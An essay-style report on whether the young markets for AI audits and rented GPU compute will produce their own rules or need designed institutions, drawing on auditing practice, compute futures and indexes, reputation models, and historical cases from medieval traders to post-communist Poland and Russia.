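# Do markets for AI audits and computing power make their own rules, or must institutions be designed first?

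## What these markets trade and what an institution is

Companies buy AI audits and computing power to build and sell artificial intelligence, and the markets for both are young. In an AI audit, an outside firm or research group checks a developer's system, or the developer's claims about it, and reports the result. Computing power for AI, or compute, usually means time on a specialised chip, a GPU, that somebody else owns. One company that rents out these chips, CoreWeave, increased its revenue from $229 million in 2023 to $5.1 billion in 2025, according to its *2025 Annual Report*.

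The rules of both markets are incomplete. Nobody has settled how much an auditor must see before signing a report, or which number counts as "the price" of an hour on a chip. On one view, traders work out such rules themselves once the state lets them trade. On another, somebody has to design the main rules and appoint the enforcers first. A third view would let private rules develop while a public body monitors them. Much of the evidence comes from older markets in commodities and audits, and from countries that moved from central planning to markets, such as China and Vietnam, which began before 1990, and Poland and Russia, which followed in the early 1990s.

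### An AI audit, from order to report

An AI evaluation tests what an AI system can do or how it behaves, such as whether it will help a user write malicious code. An AI audit is an outside check of a developer's claims, systems or practices against a stated standard, and it often includes evaluations. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) also distinguishes verification, which means confirming that a particular claim is true, such as a claim about how much compute was used to train a model.

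Suppose a large developer is about to release a new model. It orders the audit itself. According to *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026), the company either invites outside evaluators or hires and pays them, and it controls the terms in both cases. (An independent verification organization is a private body that a government licenses or designates to assess AI systems.) The contract is usually a one-off. Brundage and colleagues write that the public rarely sees its terms, and that developers can substantially influence when the audit happens, what it covers and what is made public afterwards.

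The auditor then needs access to the model. With the most limited kind, called black-box access, it can only send the model questions and read the answers, as any customer can. A deeper audit might examine the model's internal workings, its training process and the company's governance records, and include interviews with staff. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) reviews earlier research and reports that developers decide who gets access and in what form, and that black-box access is not enough for many rigorous audits. Kalkar and colleagues cite reports of developers limiting access to model details and demanding results on very tight deadlines. In September 2026, however, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let evaluators work inside their labs with privileges like an employee's.

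Brundage and colleagues recommend two versions of the audit report. The developer's board and executives, and in some cases a regulator, would get the full text, and everybody else would get a summary or a redacted copy. Kalkar and colleagues argue that a finding should apply only to the version of the system that the auditor tested, and only to the setting of the test, because an update or a new use can change the result.

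Most of those who rely on an audit's result had no part in ordering it. They include companies choosing which model to build on, insurers deciding whether to cover AI-related harm, investors, and government agencies without the staff to test models themselves.

### An hour on a chip

Compute is sold by the GPU-hour, the use of one GPU for one hour. The simplest way to buy it is on demand, where the customer starts a machine, pays by the hour and stops when the job is done. Providers post an on-demand price and seldom change it. When demand rises, the machines fill up first and the price jumps later, as SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* explains. Spot compute is capacity for immediate use at the going price. Cloud companies use "spot" more narrowly, for spare machines that they usually sell at a discount and can take back at short notice.

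Reserved compute is capacity that a customer books for a set period. According to AWS's *Amazon EC2 Capacity Blocks for ML*, customers of Amazon's cloud business can book a cluster of up to 512 GPUs for up to six months, as much as eight weeks ahead. The same eight-GPU server in Virginia cost $34.61 an hour as a reserved block and $55.04 on demand, according to HKU SPACE's *Secure short-term GPU capacity for ML workloads with EC2 Capacity Blocks*.

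The biggest deals are more like a factory lease. CoreWeave's customers mostly sign "take-or-pay" contracts, under which they pay for the agreed capacity whether they use it or not. At the end of 2025 these contracts averaged about five years, and the company had $60.7 billion of signed business still to deliver. According to SemiAnalysis, most compute is sold on contracts of six months or more, at privately negotiated prices. SemiAnalysis put the one-year rental price of an H100, a widely used Nvidia chip, at $1.70 an hour in October 2025 and $2.35 the following March. That increase raised the cost of renting a thousand of them for a year from about $14.9 million to about $20.6 million.

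Because the parties keep their prices private, several firms now publish a price index, an average of rental prices that contracts can use as a reference. The indexes measure different things. SemiAnalysis surveys more than 100 market participants each month about one-year contracts. Compute Desk (2026) uses verified private deals for bulk reserved capacity. Silicon Data's index, which underlies the contracts described in CME Group's *The new currency for the AI economy*, tracks hourly on-demand rents at smaller, specialised clouds and excludes the largest providers.

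The choice of index matters most for a cash-settled future, a contract that pays the difference between an agreed price and a later index value, with nothing delivered. CME Group, the large American exchange company, proposes contracts of 730 GPU-hours, which is one GPU running for an average month. Suppose an AI company expects to rent 1,000 H100s for a month next spring and buys 1,000 contracts at $2.50 an hour. If the index ends at $3.00, the company receives 50 cents on each of 730,000 GPU-hours, or $365,000, which helps cover the higher rent. If the index ends at $2.20, the company pays $219,000 but rents more cheaply. The contracts protect the company only to the extent that the index moves with its own rent. The price of a private one-year deal can rise by 70 cents an hour while an on-demand index stays flat, in which case the future pays nothing. American regulators were still reviewing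 CME's contracts in early December 2026, while a venue regulated in the European Union had just listed some of its own, as *Perpetuals Technology Powers First Compute Futures Market on an EU-Regulated Trading Venue* reports.

### Rules, and what makes people keep them

A market institution is a rule that traders expect to hold, together with whatever makes them keep it, such as habit, reputation, a private body, a court or a regulator. The second part of the definition is important because a rule that nobody keeps has no effect on how people trade.

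Making a rule, following it, and punishing breaches are separate jobs, and different people can do each. In a long compute lease, the two companies' lawyers write the take-or-pay clause. The tenant may then pay mainly because it will want more chips next year, and if it stops paying, the landlord can go to court. A market can also have plenty of one of these and too little of another. AI auditing has many proposed rules, but Kalkar and colleagues describe the bodies that would accredit auditors or settle disputes as still nascent, so it is hard to say who would punish a careless auditor.

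People often confuse four ways of organising a market, and a weekly vegetable market shows how they differ. Suppose the town council lets anyone set up a stall in the square and does nothing more, so that trade is *permitted*. Laws against theft and fraud still apply, but there is no rule about scales, and a shopper who suspects they were sold less than a full kilo can do little except try another stall next week.

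After a few seasons the stallholders form an association. They agree on standard weights, check one another's scales and expel anyone who cheats. The market is now *self-governing*. This is a form of private ordering, in which traders, or bodies they set up, make and enforce the rules without the state. The market becomes *supervised* when the council later sends an inspector. The association still writes the rules and checks the scales, but the inspector tests whether it does so properly and can fine or overrule it.

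The market would have been *designed* if the council had written the rule on weights, licensed the stallholders and appointed the inspector before trading began. The difference lies in when the rules are written as much as in who writes them. A council that steps in after ten years of trade can copy what the stallholders have learned, but it must also deal with stallholders who are used to their own scales.

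Actual markets move between these arrangements. American commodity exchanges, for example, went from self-governing to supervised. The *Request for Comment on the Listing of Compute Derivatives Contracts* (2026) from the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the American futures regulator, cites a Supreme Court opinion on the exchanges of the 19th century, which operated under rules "developed by the traders themselves". Today's exchanges still write and enforce their own trading rules, but a statute lists the principles those rules must meet, and the CFTC checks that they do.

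### What makes these two markets difficult

An audit is a credence good, meaning a service whose quality the buyer cannot judge even after buying it. If an auditor reports no serious problem in a model, readers cannot tell whether the model is sound or the auditor did not look very hard. Events may never settle the question, because a dangerous flaw can go years without causing an accident. Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance for AI audits, and only at the highest could an auditor rule out serious deception by the audited company. They judge the top two levels not yet feasible.

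Much of the benefit of an audit goes to people who do not pay for it. If a careful audit stops a model from helping criminals attack a hospital's computers, the patients benefit, but the developer pays for the audit. The developer gets some of the benefit too. Brundage and colleagues expect audited companies to catch faults before they become expensive, win over cautious customers and have evidence for use in court. *AI Governance through Markets* (2025) adds that public certificates put a company's reputation at stake. The size of these benefits depends on whether customers can tell a thorough audit from a lenient one. If they cannot, the thorough audit costs more without earning more trust, so a developer has a reason to buy a lenient one.

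Compute has nearly the opposite problem. A renter can time a job and see whether the machines performed, but has trouble finding out whether the price was normal. Carmen Li, head of Silicon Data, says in a statement from CME Group (2026) that two companies could pay very different prices for identical capacity without knowing it. Li sells one of the indexes meant to solve this, but the CFTC similarly describes a fragmented market in which most of the value is in private two-party deals and prices vary a great deal by provider, region and contract type.

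GPU-hours can't be stored, so an hour in which a GPU stands idle is lost. A grain merchant who expects a shortage can fill a warehouse now and sell later, which ties today's price to next year's and softens the swings, but nobody can do that with GPU-hours. The chips also age, and *A Defaultable-Commodity Framework for Compute Capacity Contracts* (2026) treats compute capacity as a non-storable good that goes out of date on a known hardware schedule. The value of an hour also depends on the chip. *From Nominal Capacity to Deliverable Compute* (2026) describes a standard unit that converts other chips' hours into H100-hours at preset rates, but somebody has to choose the rates, and owners of different chips will care about the choice.

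### Where the positions part

Everyone in this argument accepts that markets need rules. Suppose, though, that a state permits trade in audits and compute but enforces only the general law of contract and fraud. Will the traders, or bodies they set up, make rules on auditors' independence or index manipulation that bind even the largest traders, and make them in time to prevent serious harm? Or must somebody build the main rules and enforcers before trade grows large, a view this report calls "design first"? The answer depends on five points and could differ between the two markets.

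1. Can traders enforce bargains themselves? A tenant who has promised $2.35 an hour for five years will be tempted to walk away if rents fall to $1. It may still pay because it expects to need the same landlord again, a practice known as relational contracting. If that works for large sums and between near-strangers, courts and regulators can come later. If it works only in small circles, trade without them will stay small or go badly.

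2. Will traders ask for good law? People who have built up wealth in a market may want courts and clear rules to protect it. They may equally prefer weak rules that they can bend, or use their money to shape the rules in their own favour, which is called capture. The hope that institutions will follow trade leans heavily on the first of these.

3. Do exchanges police manipulation, the moving of a price or an index on purpose to profit from contracts tied to it? An exchange that lets cheats run free may lose its other customers. But it also earns fees from trading, and the cheat may be one of its best clients. With compute the worry is quite specific: the CFTC asks what would stop a provider from shifting an index by changing its own posted rate.

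4. Do auditors stay honest when the company they examine pays them? An auditor with a name for leniency should find that its signature is worth less. An auditor with a name for severity may find that nobody hires it. Which pull is stronger probably depends on who chooses the auditor and who can see the work.

5. Do designers know enough in advance? In August 2026 the CFTC was still asking the public which existing commodity compute most resembles, and whether any published price series was fit to settle a contract. Kalkar and colleagues, who want verification bodies designed with care, concede that much of the knowledge needed to do it does not yet exist. Waiting for that knowledge has a price too. Brundage and colleagues note that cars, aircraft and food now often face stricter independent scrutiny than AI does, and that in many cases such oversight began only after a major disaster.

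## The case that markets make their own rules once trade is allowed

The standard economic theory of markets explains little about where rules come from, though people who want traders to make their own rules often appeal to it. In the general equilibrium models that Kenneth Arrow and Gérard Debreu developed in the 1950s, every household starts with property that nobody disputes, and prices adjust until supply equals demand in all markets at once. Nobody steals or fails to deliver what they promised. Under certain conditions the outcome is efficient, meaning no change could make one person better off without making someone else worse off. As Demsetz (1974) observes in *Toward a Theory of Property Rights*, economists usually take property rights "as a datum" and then try to explain prices and quantities.

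On a fair reading, neoclassical theory describes what markets do once property and contracts are secure. It does not predict that traders will secure them or imply that a state must. The models aren't even an argument for markets over planning. Roháč (2013) points out that when economists argued in the early 20th century over whether a socialist state could plan an economy rationally, the advocates of planning were the ones who used general equilibrium tools, to try to show that planners could reach the same result as a market.

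The claim that rules arise by themselves is a further inference. Its supporters draw mainly on Ronald Coase, Harold Demsetz and Friedrich Hayek, and add a theory of reputation to explain why anyone would follow the rules.

### From bargaining to rules

According to the Coase theorem, if bargaining costs nothing, the parties will reach the arrangement that creates the most wealth, whoever holds the legal right at the start. Suppose a rancher's cattle trample $300 worth of a neighbour's crops every year, and a fence would cost $100 a year. If the law makes the rancher pay for the damage, the rancher will build the fence, and if it doesn't, the farmer will pay for the fence, because $100 is less than $300.

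If people can bargain their way around a bad rule, perhaps they can also bargain their way to a good one. Coase did not draw that conclusion. The farmer and the rancher must know at the outset whether the rancher is liable, as a FindLaw article on the theorem notes, because otherwise neither of them owns a right they could sell.

Bargaining also has costs. In his Nobel Prize lecture, *The Institutional Structure of Production*, Coase (1991) calls the theorem a stepping stone towards studying economies with transaction costs, such as the costs of finding out prices, drawing up contracts and settling disputes. Coase argues that in such economies people's rights will largely be what the law says they are, because negotiating around the law is too expensive. *Understanding The Problem of Social Cost* argues that Coase's admirers and critics both focused on the non-empirical part of the original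 article and missed its call for a different method.

The lecture does give an example of self-made rules, though. Stock and produce exchanges set what members may trade, when, and how they settle, and Coase calls the result "a private law". He thought such a law would be hard to establish among scattered dealers with very different interests, as in retailing, so state law would have to govern them. By that reasoning, an exchange for compute futures should be able to write its own rules, but companies that rent GPUs from one another in private deals would find it harder.

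Econlib's *Toward a Constitutional Theory of Property Rights* summarises Demsetz's thesis that people create new property rights when the gains from taking an externality into account outgrow the costs of doing so. An externality is an effect on somebody other than the person who causes it, as when a hunter kills a beaver and leaves fewer for everyone else.

When people hunted only for their own food and clothing, that loss was small. The commercial fur trade made pelts valuable and increased hunting, so dividing up the land became worth the trouble, and a family with its own territory had a reason to leave some beavers to breed. Demsetz's *The Emergence of Property Rights* takes its evidence from the anthropologist Eleanor Leacock, who studied the Montagnes, an indigenous people around Quebec. Leacock found that private rights in land and the fur trade had developed closely together, both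 over time and from place to place.

This is good evidence that rights emerge where they are valuable, but it doesn't explain who does the work of creating them. Suppose a rule would be worth $1,000 to each of 500 traders and would cost $20,000 to draft and negotiate. The group would gain $480,000, but a trader who paid for it alone would lose $19,000, so each may wait for somebody else to pay. A small group, or one with a large member who benefits a lot, is more likely to get its rule.

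In *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945), Hayek pointed out that much of the knowledge that makes an economy work is local and short-lived, such as a shipper's knowledge that a certain steamer is about to leave half empty. No planner could collect it all. Roháč reports that economists of the Austrian school, who build on Hayek, go further and hold that much of this knowledge would not exist without a market in which people discover it.

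The same reasoning can apply to rules. Traders try different terms, drop the ones that cause trouble and copy the ones that work, and what most of them already do later becomes law. An official who writes the rule first has to guess which terms will work. I think this is the strongest of the three arguments when a rule concerns only the buyer and seller, such as how much downtime a GPU rental company may have before it owes a refund.

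The argument is weaker where a rule would protect outsiders, because traders have no special knowledge of harms to other people and less reason to learn about them.

### What reformers expected in Poland and Russia

On 1 January 1990 Poland's new Solidarity-led government freed most prices, opened the country to imports and let importers buy foreign currency at a single rate. Lipton and Sachs (1990), who had both advised Solidarity, predicted the effects in *Creating a Market Economy in Eastern Europe*. They expected private firms in some trades, such as food processing, to compete effectively with state firms within weeks, provided that price signals were right. Over a longer period, they expected "natural market forces" to narrow the gap between Poland's income per head, about $1,100 a year, and Western Europe's, which was more than ten times higher.

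Part of this had happened within three months of the programme's start. Farmers' markets sprang up all over Poland from the second week of January, including one in the street outside the Ministry of Finance. Independent butchers opened illegally. Packaged food turned up on informal stalls, although three chains had previously handled over 90% of retail trade. *Prospects for Russia's Economic Reforms* (Lipton and Sachs, 1992) describes similar "spontaneous market activity" in Russia within months of the first reforms.

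These traders didn't wait for new laws, but their trade needed few institutions. A shopper who buys potatoes for cash can inspect them first, and neither side owes the other anything afterwards. Such trade is therefore weak evidence about a five-year lease on computing power, or about an audit whose quality the buyer can't judge.

Lipton and Sachs wanted Eastern Europe to build the institutions that all Western European countries shared, rather than leave that work to traders. These included a commercial law to protect private ownership and an independent financial system. Their list for Poland included bankruptcy procedures, a programme against monopolies and better regulation of banks. They also asked for conflict-of-interest laws to stop managers of state firms from moving assets into their own private companies. They called the transition "a seamless web" because each reform depended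 on others. They favoured free markets partly because they doubted that officials who had spent their careers planning the economy could regulate monopoly prices or run an industrial policy well.

Sachs (1994), in *Shock Therapy in Poland*, says that a government can dismantle central planning in days or months, but that building commercial law and courts takes years. By 1994 Poland had around 2 million private businesses, most of them very small family firms. The law developed quickly too, but largely by copying. Poland revived its commercial laws from between the two world wars and adapted others from the European Union, which it hoped to join. Some law did grow out of trade, as foreign law firms brought new concepts into the deals they worked on.

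Poland let trade grow faster than its institutions for a few years while the government imported rules that other countries had tested for decades. A government that wants rules for AI audits can't copy tested rules from another country, though it can borrow from financial auditing.

In *Is the Transition to the Market Too Important to Be Left to the Market?*, the Austrian school economist Peter Boettke compares markets to weeds that come up wherever people can gain from exchange. Some people went on trading even between 1918 and 1921, when the Soviet state threatened private traders with death. Boettke argues that the Soviet economy always had owners, regardless of the law, because particular people controlled each asset and informal rules governed its use. He concludes that reformers should start from these existing claims. Following Hayek, he also treats law as a written record of rules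 that people already observe, and he expects rules with no basis in existing practice to have limited effect.

Boettke expects informal rules to fill the gap when formal ones are missing or incoherent, but says how well they work is an empirical question. The essay's figures are discouraging. In Moscow, 39% of private shops reported that the mafia had contacted them in the previous six months, against 8% in Warsaw. Moscow's shops also took longer to register (2.7 months against 0.7) and received more inspections (19 a year against 9). Boettke argues that the state's poor enforcement and heavy interference pushed trade underground, where other enforcers took over. That may be right, but the figures also fit the view that institutions must be designed first, since many of Moscow's shopkeepers got a private enforcer they surely hadn't chosen.

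Boettke concedes that a limited state may itself have to be built deliberately. In a shorter version of the same essay, Boettke and Leeson (2003) argue that the best sign of a successful transition is a growing number of new private firms, because new firms will only feel confident enough to enter where the institutions for growth and stability are in place. This is a difficulty for the view that rules follow trade, because it implies that the institutions existed before the firms entered.

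### Why a trader would keep a promise

People also need a reason to keep a rule, and without a court the obvious one is reputation. A simple model shows when reputation is enough.

Suppose a seller earns h on every honest trade, and could earn c on a single trade by cheating. The seller values a dollar from the next trade at δ dollars today, where δ is a number between 0 and 1. It is lower if the seller is impatient or may soon leave the business. A lifetime of honest trading is then worth

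h + δh + δ²h + … = h/(1 − δ).

If everybody hears about a cheat and refuses to trade with them again, a seller who cheats earns c once and nothing afterwards. The seller therefore does at least as well by staying honest if h/(1 − δ) ≥ c. With h = $10 and δ = 0.9, honest trading is worth $100, so the seller won't cheat to make $40.

Now suppose that news of the cheating reaches later partners only with probability q, and that otherwise the seller carries on as before. The seller's future business, seen from today, is worth δh/(1 − δ), and a cheat keeps it with probability 1 − q. Honesty pays if

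h/(1 − δ) ≥ c + (1 − q) × δh/(1 − δ),

which rearranges to

q ≥ (c − h)(1 − δ)/(δh).

With c = $40, cheating earns the seller an extra $30 today and puts $90 of future profit at risk. The seller stays honest only if the chance of exposure is at least 30/90, or one in three. The threshold is the same for a seller who plans to cheat every time until exposed.

The key condition is therefore the spread of information, and information must spread more widely when the seller can gain more by cheating. If the seller could make $70 by cheating, q would have to be at least two in three. Above $100, even certain exposure would not deter cheating. If the seller is less sure of staying in business, with δ = 0.8, q must be at least three in four to deter cheating even for the original $40.

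For an audit, q is the chance that somebody discovers the auditor was careless and then tells the auditor's future clients. If each step happens half the time, q is one in four, and the auditor in the example cheats. The first step is easier for a company that rents GPUs, because it usually notices when the machines fail, but it still has to tell other renters.

The model also assumes that partners who hear the news will refuse to deal with the cheat. But a merchant might accept a good price from a known cheat and hope to be treated honestly. Groups that enforce their own bargains therefore need a way to spread the news and a reason for members to act on it.

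### How merchants, dealers and miners did it

Paul Milgrom, Douglass North and Barry Weingast gave the best-known theoretical answer in *The Role of Institutions in the Revival of Trade* (1990). They modelled a private judge at a medieval trade fair who cannot seize anyone's goods. Before a deal, a merchant pays the judge a small fee to learn whether the other side has any unpaid judgments. Only merchants who have asked can bring a complaint if their partner cheats them. If the judge awards damages and the cheat doesn't pay, the judge records the unpaid judgment and reports it to the next merchant who asks about the cheat.

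This solves both problems. One person keeps the list, so nobody needs to know the history of every trader at the fair, and merchants have a reason to consult the list because they lose their protection if they don't. For the system to work, the fee must be small compared with the gains from trade, and the judge must value future fees more than a bribe.

The model shows that private judges could have supported trade at the great fairs of Champagne in the 12th and 13th centuries, but not that they did. Jeremy Edwards and Sheilagh Ogilvie reviewed the historical evidence in *What Lessons for Economic Development Can We Draw from the Champagne Fairs?* (2012). They concluded that public authorities enforced contracts at the fairs, and that the fairs' success and decline depended heavily on what the rulers did.

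Avner Greif's work on the Maghribi traders draws on their letters, many of which survived in the storeroom of a Cairo synagogue. The Maghribis were Jewish merchants who traded around the Mediterranean in the 11th century. A merchant in Egypt might send goods to an agent in Sicily, who could easily underreport the sale price. Greif argued in *Reputation and Coalitions in Medieval Trade* (1989) that the merchants hired agents from within their own group, passed on news in their letters and collectively refused to employ anyone who had cheated a member. In one case from the 1050s, merchants as far away as Sicily broke off dealings with an agent in Jerusalem after somebody accused him of embezzlement.

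Edwards and Ogilvie also challenged this in *Contract Enforcement, Institutions, and Social Capital* (2012). In their reading of the letters, the Maghribis used courts and formal partnerships, did business with outsiders, and left little evidence of collective boycotts. Greif replied that year that many of the legal cases they cited did not involve overseas agents, and that a count across the surviving documents showed that courts played only a marginal role in long-distance trade. The two sides still disagree about how much courts mattered. But even if Greif is right, the merchants belonged to a fairly closed community whose members wrote to one another constantly, so their q was unusually high.

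Lisa Bernstein's *Opting Out of the Legal System* (1992) describes a modern example, New York's diamond dealers, that avoids the trouble with medieval sources. The dealers hand over valuable stones on credit, often without a written contract, and members of their club agree to take disputes to its arbitrators instead of a court. The club can fine, suspend or expel a member. If a dealer fails to pay an award, the club posts the dealer's name and picture, and diamond exchanges in other countries learn of it. That comes close to a q of one, and losing access to the club can end a career. The state still has a role, because the winning party can ask a New York court to enforce the award, and the police deal with theft.

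The California Gold Rush is harder to explain by reputation, because most of the miners were strangers who didn't expect to stay. The rush began in 1848, but Congress passed no statute on who could mine federal land until 1866. The miners met and wrote codes for their districts, which set the size of a claim and how long its holder could leave it unworked. John Umbeck, who studied these codes in *The California Gold Rush* (1977), later argued in *Might Makes Rights* (1981) that the codes depended on force. Most miners had guns, so a division of the land could last only if each miner preferred the claim it gave him to a fight over a bigger one.

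In *Order Without Law?* (2005), Karen Clay and Gavin Wright describe a less orderly Gold Rush. They found that the codes covered how a miner could lose a claim as well as how to hold one, so they protected newcomers looking for land about as much as the people already digging. Miners moved on quickly, and disputes and claim-jumping were common. In Clay and Wright's view, the codes regulated a race for gold more than they created secure property. Some districts also barred Chinese miners. The Gold Rush supports the claim that strangers can make rules quickly when they need them, but it also shows that those rules may do little for people who had no part in making them.

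All of these groups could deny a cheat something, whether future business, club membership or a piece of ground. Surveys of firms in post-communist countries have since tested how well reputation deters cheating in larger and more anonymous markets.

### Applying the argument to AI

*AI Governance through Markets* applies a version of this argument to AI. It starts from the observation that many companies hesitate to adopt AI because they can't measure the risk. A project's value to a company, in the paper's formula, is its expected return minus a penalty for uncertainty:

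risk-adjusted value = E(X) − λσ(X).

Here E(X) is the expected return, σ(X) is how widely the possible returns vary, and λ is how much the company dislikes risk. A bank that expects to make $10 million from an AI system, with a spread of $6 million and a λ of 1.5, would value the project at only $1 million. If an audit showed the system was more predictable than the bank had feared, and cut the spread to $4 million, the value would rise to $4 million. The bank should be willing to pay up to $3 million for that audit, even if no law requires one.

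The paper describes four ways this demand for certainty could discipline AI companies. Insurers could charge less for safer systems or refuse to cover reckless ones. Auditors could check what developers say about their products, much as companies bought audits of their accounts before the law required them. Large customers could write safety standards into their purchasing rules, and investors could examine a company's risks before investing. In the reputation model, auditors and investors raise q, while insurers and customers increase what a company loses from bad news.

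The paper's most convincing example of the market at work comes from commercial property. When insurers raised their premiums in areas prone to natural disasters, owners replaced roofs and made other improvements to get better rates. But insurers have long records of storm damage, and the damage from any one storm is limited to one region. Their records for AI are much shorter. The paper also warns that many companies build on the same few models, so one fault could cause failures across whole industries, and an insurer could face all of those claims at once.

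Its other examples depend heavily on the state. Zoom, the video-call company, hired outside security firms and strengthened its encryption after criticism in 2020, but it also faced a case from the Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer protection agency. Investors put pressure on BP after its 2010 oil spill in the Gulf of Mexico, which cost the company $65 billion in clean-up and legal settlements, but BP owed much of that money because the law made it liable. The main examples of purchasing power, the American military and NASA, are parts of the government.

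*AI Governance through Markets* calls for standardised disclosures so that insurers, customers and investors can compare AI systems, and it does not claim that market forces alone can protect society. Somebody would have to write the disclosure standard and get the largest developers to follow it. The formula also leaves out harm to outsiders, such as the patients of a hacked hospital, unless somebody adds it or a court, regulator or angry customer makes the company pay.

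## The case that institutions must be designed first

Supporters and opponents of designing rules in advance start from the same gap in economic theory but draw opposite conclusions. In his Nobel Prize lecture, *Economic Performance through Time* (North, 1993), the economic historian Douglass North argued that neoclassical theory is a poor guide to building markets because it deals with how markets operate, "not with how markets develop".

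North mainly objects that the theory ignores the cost of making and enforcing deals. North cites an estimate that these costs made up 45% of American national product in 1970. North accepts that reputation is usually enough to get people in small groups to keep their deals, but argues that trade among strangers needs institutions backed by a political system. North says most societies in history never built such institutions.

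Others made the same argument about Eastern Europe. Coase, whom supporters of self-made rules often quote, said in 1991 that the former communist countries could have no significant market economy without the right institutions. Mancur Olson, an economist who studied why groups fail to act in their shared interest, wrote for Project Syndicate in 1996 that in an anarchy people own property only "as a dog owns a bone".

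North was much less sure that anyone could deliberately create the institutions. A country that copies another's laws will get different results, because its informal norms differ and change slowly. North also admitted that nobody knew how to create flexible institutions quickly. The lecture therefore strongly supports the claim that markets need institutions, but gives weaker support to the claim that governments can design them.

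### Market design

A younger group of economists works in market design, which turns economic theory into rules for particular marketplaces, as Kominers, Teytelboym and Crawford (2017) explain in *An invitation to market design*. The Stanford economist John McMillan, a leading writer in the field, lists five things a market needs to work well: information flows smoothly, law or custom protects property, people can trust one another's promises, side effects on third parties are limited, and sellers compete (McMillan 2002). By this list, the compute market is weakest on information, since most prices are private, and the audit market is weakest on trust and side effects.

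The field's best-known success is the sale of radio spectrum to phone companies. A licence for one region is often worth more to a company that also holds the licence next door, so selling them one at a time would have worked badly. Theorists invented an auction in which companies bid on all the licences at once, over many rounds. It raised billions of dollars and matched licences to firms well, according to McMillan's *Market Design* (2003). But McMillan calls spectrum a special case, because it needs far fewer supporting rules than a stock market or a labour market.

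Alvin Roth's work on the market for new doctors bears more closely on whether markets make their own rules, because that market ran for decades without a designer. Roth (2008) says in *What have we learned from market design?* that a marketplace has to bring enough people together at the same time, give them time to compare offers, and make it safe for them to be honest about what they want.

From 1900, American hospitals competed for medical graduates by hiring them earlier and earlier. By 1945 some were hiring students almost two years before graduation, when nobody could tell which students were good. In *Interview with Alvin Roth* (Clement, 2015), Roth says that everyone understood the waste, but no hospital could risk waiting while its rivals hired. The medical schools then agreed to withhold students' records until a fixed date. That stopped the early hiring, but hospitals began giving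 students less time to answer offers, because a hospital whose first choice took ten days to say no would find that its second choice had accepted another job. Eventually some hospitals demanded an answer during the phone call.

In the early 1950s the medical associations set up a clearinghouse. Students and hospitals ranked each other, and a central procedure matched them. The clearinghouse still runs today, with some changes.

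This is good evidence that competition can leave everybody with a bad rule for half a century. It is weaker evidence for designing rules *first*, because the associations were repairing a market whose faults they knew well. The state also didn't build the clearinghouse or force anyone to use it.

Roth (2018) writes of wheat in *Marketplaces, Markets, and Market Design*: "It takes a lot of design to make something into a commodity market." The Chicago Board of Trade defined grades such as "#2 hard red winter wheat" so that buyers no longer had to inspect the grain or care who was selling it. Somebody would likewise have to define a standard GPU-hour, specifying the chip, the network connection and how much downtime is allowed. Roth says that both governments and private bodies can set such standards.

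### Rules as public goods

The case for designing AI's market institutions early has four premises. Rules are public goods, so traders supply too few of them. Early rules are hard to change. The first firms to grow rich will shape whatever rules come later. Trade can also harm outsiders, and traders don't take those losses into account.

A public good is something people can use whether or not they helped pay for it. Suppose ten firms would each gain $3 million from a common standard that costs $12 million to write. Together they would gain $18 million after the cost, but a firm that wrote the standard alone would lose $9 million, so no firm writes it.

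The firms could split the bill, each paying $1.2 million and coming out $1.8 million ahead. But a firm that stayed out while the other nine paid would keep the full $3 million, and every firm can see this. Olson made this problem famous in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), which Woodruff (2001) calls perhaps the best-known social science monograph of the century.

Now suppose that one of the ten is much larger and would gain $15 million. It will write the standard by itself because it comes out $3 million ahead, and the other nine will benefit without paying. The group as a whole gains $42 million before the cost.

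The large firm also chooses what goes into the standard. For the same $12 million, it could write a second version that suits its own products better, worth $20 million to itself and only $1 million to each of the others. The total value would fall from $42 million to $29 million, but the large firm would gain $5 million, so it would pick the second version. The small firms would lose $18 million between them, so together they could afford to pay the large firm to keep the first version. But none of them would pay $5 million alone to gain $2 million, so they would have to organise, which is the problem they started with.

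A market with a few dominant firms should therefore get some rules fairly early without the state's help, but it will lack rules that those firms dislike. In compute, a large chip owner might pay for a standard GPU-hour whose conversion rates favor its own chips. In auditing, a large developer might pay for a common report format, which saves it work, but not for a rule that lets auditors see more than it wants to show.

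Trade associations do often write rules, and they can overcome the free-rider problem if they can keep non-members out. If only members may use the standard, a firm will pay $1.2 million for something worth $3 million, because otherwise it gets nothing. A futures exchange can exclude non-members because it controls who trades on it. Excluding them is harder with a published auditing standard, which anyone can read and claim to follow.

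Associations also have to get their members to keep the rules. Roth told Clement that federal judges have tried perhaps a dozen times in 30 years to agree on when to hire law clerks, and that they cheated each time. The doctors' clearinghouse lasted, even though it had no more power to punish than the judges did.

In the 1960s, regions of Britain's National Health Service set up their own clearinghouses, which used different procedures to match students with employers. Some procedures were "stable", meaning that no student and employer would both have preferred each other to the matches they got. The stable ones survived and most of the others failed. In Newcastle, which had an unstable procedure, students and employers began agreeing privately beforehand and then listing only each other. Regions differ in other ways too, so John Kagel and Roth compared the Newcastle and Edinburgh procedures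 in a laboratory, with everything else equal. The difference in procedure was enough to explain why Edinburgh's had succeeded and Newcastle's had failed.

A voluntary rule can last if nobody gains by getting around it. A standard GPU-hour might meet this condition, because once most buyers use one unit, a seller who insists on another will lose business. A rule that audits must be strict probably doesn't meet it, because a developer with something to hide gains by finding a lenient auditor.

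Associations may need help from the state even when their rules work. In 2002 three former residents sued over the doctors' match, claiming it was a conspiracy to hold down wages. The court dismissed the case after Congress passed a 2004 law declaring the match good for competition. AI developers who agreed on which auditors to accept could face a similar suit.

### Why early rules last

Suppose the ten firms have a standard worth $3 million a year to each, and somebody invents a better one. The new standard would be worth $5 million a year to each firm once all ten use it, but nothing to a firm that uses it alone, because its results couldn't be compared with anyone else's. No firm wants to switch first, so all ten may keep the worse standard for years. Economists call this lock-in. North uses a broader term, path dependence, for the way the past constrains later choices, and adds that people's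 beliefs and habits adjust to the rules they already have.

*Missed Markets* (Polishchuk, 1997), an essay on Russia, applies this idea to missing institutions. It argues that traders fill a gap in the rules with whatever works for them at the time, rather than wait for a good rule, and that the substitute can be harmful and hard to remove.

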